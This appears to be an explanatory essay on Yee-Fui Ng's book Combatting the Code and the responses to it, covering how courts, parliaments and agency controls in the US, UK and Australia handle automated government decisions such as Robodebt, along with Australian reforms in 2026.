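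In Britain, faults in the Horizon accounting software made money appear to be missing from local post offices. Ng writes that the state-owned Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, who ran these branches, between 2000 and 2014. Some went to prison, and she reports at least four suicides. This case fits her subject less neatly than the others because people made the decisions to prosecute, based on false evidence from the software.

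Ng's explanation is good evidence of why she wrote the book, but it does not explain her 2019 article, whose case study was a mistaken tax letter. Robodebt may have influenced her by then, since it was already notorious and soon became part of her work for the Attorney-General's Department. The Michigan and Post Office scandals probably influenced her later, because neither appears in the 2020 article or the Kerr Committee piece. They are more likely to explain why she compared three countries than why she began writing about automation.

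## What does Combatting the Code argue, and how have other scholars responded?

*Combatting the Code* compares how the law in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia deals with automated government decisions. Ng argues that people can sometimes defeat a bad system in court, but that by then it has usually harmed many others. She therefore treats litigation as a last resort. She also wants political controls, exercised by parliaments and oversight bodies, and managerial controls inside the agencies that use the software.

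Ng's main subject is mass adjudication, the millions of decisions that agencies make each year on social security, tax, immigration and veterans' affairs. She also covers facial recognition by police, but leaves out uses that rarely affect anyone's rights, such as forecasting the weather or reading postcodes on envelopes. She compares three liberal democracies that have automated heavily but protect individuals differently. The US has a constitutional bill of rights, and the UK took human rights and data protection law from Europe. Australia has little of either and relies mostly on ordinary administrative law.

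Ng does not want governments to go back to paper. Americans waited an average of more than 605 days for a social security hearing in 2017, and 10,000 of them died waiting that year. Results also depended heavily on the adjudicator, with some approving 3 per cent of claims and others 88 per cent. Software could plausibly do better. But she thinks governments also automate because technology is fashionable, and that they try it first on people with little power, using it to look for welfare fraud rather than insider trading.

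That fashion is also the subject of her "cult of innovation" chapter with Gray in *Automation in Governance*.

### Four legal routes

Most of the successful cases in the book are challenges to a system's outputs, and Ng found examples in Britain, Australia and the US. Claimants in Britain and Australia argue that the decision was irrational, while those in the US rely on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

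Claimants have done much worse when they attack the inputs, usually by arguing that biased data produced a discriminatory result. Some American judges, for example, use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a convicted person will reoffend. Journalists found that it was more likely to wrongly label African Americans as high-risk, although its makers disputed this. Discrimination claims involve intention, causation and impact, which Ng finds hard to prove against an AI system. Software has no intentions, and the agency usually holds the data that would reveal a pattern across thousands of people.

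A third option is to challenge how the government shares or keeps personal data. This has worked only in the UK, and Ng credits its data protection law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

Freedom of information (FOI) differs in giving people evidence rather than a remedy. The main obstacle Ng identifies is that software vendors claim their code is a trade secret. She rates the UK's arrangements highest because they combine ordinary FOI requests with a right to know that a decision is automated and to receive meaningful information about its logic. That right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main data protection law.

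### The reasoning in *Amato*

The Robodebt test case *Amato v Commonwealth* is a good example of an attack on outputs. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) describes what happened to its client, Deanna Amato. Centrelink averaged her annual income, decided that she owed A$2,754 and sent eight letters to an address she had left. She learned of the debt only when Centrelink took her tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she sued, Centrelink checked with her former employer and her bank, and found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48.

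Ng writes that the Federal Court "held" the basis for these debts to be irrational and therefore unlawful, which overstates the case's authority. Justice Davies made the orders by consent, so later courts will probably give them less weight than a ruling in a contested case.

The orders do contain some reasoning, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court*. Davies found "no probative material" to support the assumption that Amato had earned her income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Without that assumption, the decision-maker could not have been satisfied that she owed the amount claimed. The court therefore tested whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

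A better-supported calculation could pass this test. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy (2021) approved the first settlement of the Robodebt class action and declared averaged debts invalid only where the government had relied solely on tax data and had no other evidence of a constant income. If a salaried worker's employer had confirmed that her pay never varied, averaging might have been good evidence. It would not matter whether a person or a computer did the calculation. Huggins (2025), in *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making*, highlights Ng's observation that the Robodebt cases do not prevent the government from automating welfare decisions with an accurate method.

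Murphy's judgment also supports Ng's view that courts act too late, though it complicates her explanation. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. The government neither appealed nor stopped, and in total it unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. Justice Beach (2026), who approved the second settlement, added in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government had received legal advice that averaging was unlawful. Legal review therefore caught the mistake fairly early in individual cases, but nobody who controlled the system acted on it.

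### Controls inside government

Political controls can address a whole system, whereas a court usually starts with one person's case. Parliamentary committees and ombudsmen can compel evidence about how an agency designed a scheme, and auditors can check whether it works. These bodies can also set standards before anything goes wrong. But their reports are mostly recommendations, which a determined government can ignore.

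Ng therefore puts much of her hope in managerial controls. She defines these as customs, practices and policies that frontline staff regard as binding and that are backed by sanctions, together with the management structures that oversee an agency's work. Before using a system, an agency would assess the system's risks and likely effect on people, including how often it might be wrong. Internal and external auditors would then check it in use. Central departments would coordinate standards across government, and agencies would tell people when a computer had made a decision and explain the result.

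Her central recommendation is a mandatory public register of the AI tools that government uses, enforced by an independent regulator. Freedom of information is a "pull" system, in which people have to ask for information, and they are unlikely to ask about a tool they don't know exists. A register would "push" the information out without anyone having to request it.

Recent Australian evidence supports her on this. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) published a study of 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, only four disclosed on their websites that they automated decisions. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and none published a policy on it. Some of the agencies that disclosed nothing may not have automated any decisions,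 but the public had no way to tell.

Managerial controls are vulnerable because they depend on managers to act on them. Officials who continued Robodebt despite legal advice and tribunal rulings might well have ignored an unfavourable impact assessment too. To address this, Ng proposes adding sanctions and outside auditors, which probably matter more than the assessment itself.

### Does British law work in practice?

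The fullest published response to the book appears to be AUSPUBLAW's November 2025 forum, in which Huggins and two other legal academics discussed it and Ng replied. All three admired the book. Alexandra Sinclair of Sydney Law School criticised it most sharply. In *Struggling to combat the code*, Sinclair (2025) accepts that Australia could use stricter privacy law, but doubts that having more legal provisions has made the British government automate more responsibly.

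She writes that no British court has upheld a claim under the GDPR articles on automated decisions. This is consistent with Ng's view that privacy challenges have succeeded in the UK, because Ng also counts claims under human rights law and other parts of data protection law. But it weakens the case for copying those articles. One of them, Article 22, covered only "solely automated" decisions. If a department says that an official looked at the file, a claimant will struggle to prove that the official did nothing useful.

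Sinclair also criticises British FOI law. The Home Office uses an automated tool to choose which couples to investigate for sham marriages. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained some information about the tool, but two tribunals let the department withhold the criteria because disclosing them risked harming law enforcement and immigration control. Removing the trade secret exemption that Ng criticises would therefore not have helped. Enforcement of data protection law is also weak. The UK Information Commissioner issued two GDPR fines in 2024–25, while Germany and Spain each issued more than 200.

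Ng concedes much in her reply. She calls British FOI a "mixed story", although her opening chapter called the UK's framework "particularly effective". On Article 22, she points to European courts that have been more sceptical of token human involvement, including a successful appeal by drivers against Uber and Ola over decisions to fine and fire them. These rulings are encouraging, but they are not evidence about British courts. Her proposed register would also need a more active regulator than the one Sinclair describes, and Ng accepts that none of the three countries has achieved this yet.

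British law has since become a less obvious model, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with looser rules. These permit most solely automated decisions as long as people can ask for safeguards such as human review.

Sinclair also questions why Ng examines only one ground of judicial review in Britain, the rationality of the outcome. English judges intervene on this ground only if no reasonable authority could have made the decision. They are especially cautious about large benefit systems, which involve practical and political judgments. Most judicial review is about process, such as whether someone received notice, a chance to respond and reasons. An opaque machine learning system threatens all three. Sinclair notes that Ng does study the equivalent American doctrine, due process.

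Ng replies that comparing three legal systems was a "mammoth task", so she kept to grounds that litigants had used against automated decisions. That limit is fair for a study of past cases, but it makes the book a less complete guide to future ones. *Amato* arguably supports Sinclair too. The orders were based on a lack of evidence for one step in the calculation, which is closer to a flaw in the process than to an outcome no reasonable official could reach.

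### Can AI-written reasons count as reasons?

Frank Pasquale, an American law professor at Cornell, is more concerned with generative AI. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025), he discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google system in appeals over unemployment benefits. The software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend a result and supply an analysis. A human referee would then sign or revise the decision. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

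A hurried referee might miss a fact the software had invented. Experts whom Pasquale quotes warned that the claimant could then be unable to get the error corrected in court, because a Nevada court cannot substitute its judgment for the referee's.

Pasquale would object even if the drafts were accurate. In *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about land that First Nations women considered sacred, a minister had a statutory duty to consider people's representations but relied on a summary of them. The judges said he had to apply his own mind to what people had written. By the same logic, a referee who reads only the software's version of a case has not considered it, however accurate that version is. Pasquale also argues that AI lacks the experience and compassion on which good judging depends. This is less persuasive, since a claimant might prefer an accurate machine to a compassionate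 but careless clerk.

Ng agrees that writing a justification is different from doing the work of justifying a decision, and says that Nevada's plan turns the referee into an error-checker. Her legal answer is the rule against fettering discretion. When a statute gives an official a choice, the official must make it and cannot hand it over to a fixed policy or, she argues, to software. If officials consistently accept the system's recommendations, their decisions may be unlawful even though they could have overridden it.

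This could work in Britain or Australia, but it does not help anyone in Nevada because, as Pasquale points out, Ng acknowledges in the book that the rule does not exist in American law. US law puts more emphasis on whether an agency has explained its decision, and a fluent AI draft may look like an excellent explanation.

Even where the rule applies, a claimant would have to prove that the official had deferred to the machine. An agency could collect evidence on this by recording how long officials spend on each case and how often they reject a recommendation. Pasquale discusses such audits but notes that they cost money and that the people with the power to impose them may not want them.

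### Building the law into the software

Huggins agrees with most of the book but wants Ng to go further on design. She would like engineers to build public law principles into automated systems from the start. Her example is the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who do not meet the conditions of their benefits. In 2022 a change in the law required officials to exercise discretion before cancelling someone's payments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations did not make sure its software complied. The system skipped that step, and the department unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025.

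Better design could have prevented this, for instance by making the software stop before each cancellation until an official recorded a decision and the reasons for it. Someone also needed to check the code again when Parliament amended the statute. An impact assessment before launch would not have been enough, because the system was already running when the law changed.

Ng's reply does not really answer this point. She cites the affair as a reason for faster reform and better governance inside agencies, but does not discuss how to put legal requirements into code. Her framework does cover the translation of rules into code, as Huggins acknowledges. Regular audits might also have found the fault, but an audit of a live system may find it only after people have lost their payments. Ng makes the same objection to relying on courts.

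The framework is still in use. Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that some of its most severe penalties, suspended for more than two years, would resume in late October 2026. The department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving its training. Welfare advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

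### Australia's promised law

The government agreed in principle to the Robodebt royal commission's call for a consistent legal framework for automation, but had not legislated one by early December 2026. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarised the results of its public consultation in August 2025, so Ng's complaint that November about the missing report was not quite right. She had a point about the slow pace, though, as the government only assigned the Attorney-General to develop the framework in July 2026.

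In one smaller change, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal legislation, now advises departments that an automated system needs express legislative authority to make administrative decisions under a statute (*Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making*, 2026). This should reduce the doubt that *Pintarich* created about whether a computer's output is a decision. But authority to automate is not itself a safeguard, and Parliament can grant it very broadly. According to iTnews, the government's 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme would let computers make determinations that involve discretion or evaluative judgment. Weisenberger reported in August that the bill had passed (*Robodebt encore?*, 2026).

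Aged care has already produced the kind of dispute Ng warned about. From November 2025, a mandatory tool decided how much support older people qualified for, and the human assessors who collected the data could not override it. People whose health had worsened sometimes received a lower classification. The health department received 834 requests for internal review, the Ombudsman began an investigation, and the Senate passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgment. The government then partly gave way. Political controls worked faster than with Robodebt, but the independent MP Kate Chaney complained that the fix covered only "clearly incorrect" results, and only in aged care.

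Kate Chaney MP introduced her own bill on 7 September. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a single standard for the whole of government, with disclosure of where agencies use automation, human override of high-risk decisions and a right to quick review. The bill would also generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgments, according to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) on OPAX, a site that tracks parliament. This is close to what Ng has argued for, but a private member's bill is unlikely to pass without the government's support.

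Privacy law is changing a little faster. The government released draft legislation on 31 August that includes a right to have personal data erased. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that this requirement can apply even if a person makes the final decision, which avoids the main weakness of Article 22. The requirement falls short of Ng's register, because anyone who wants to know what the government has automated will have to read each agency's policy.
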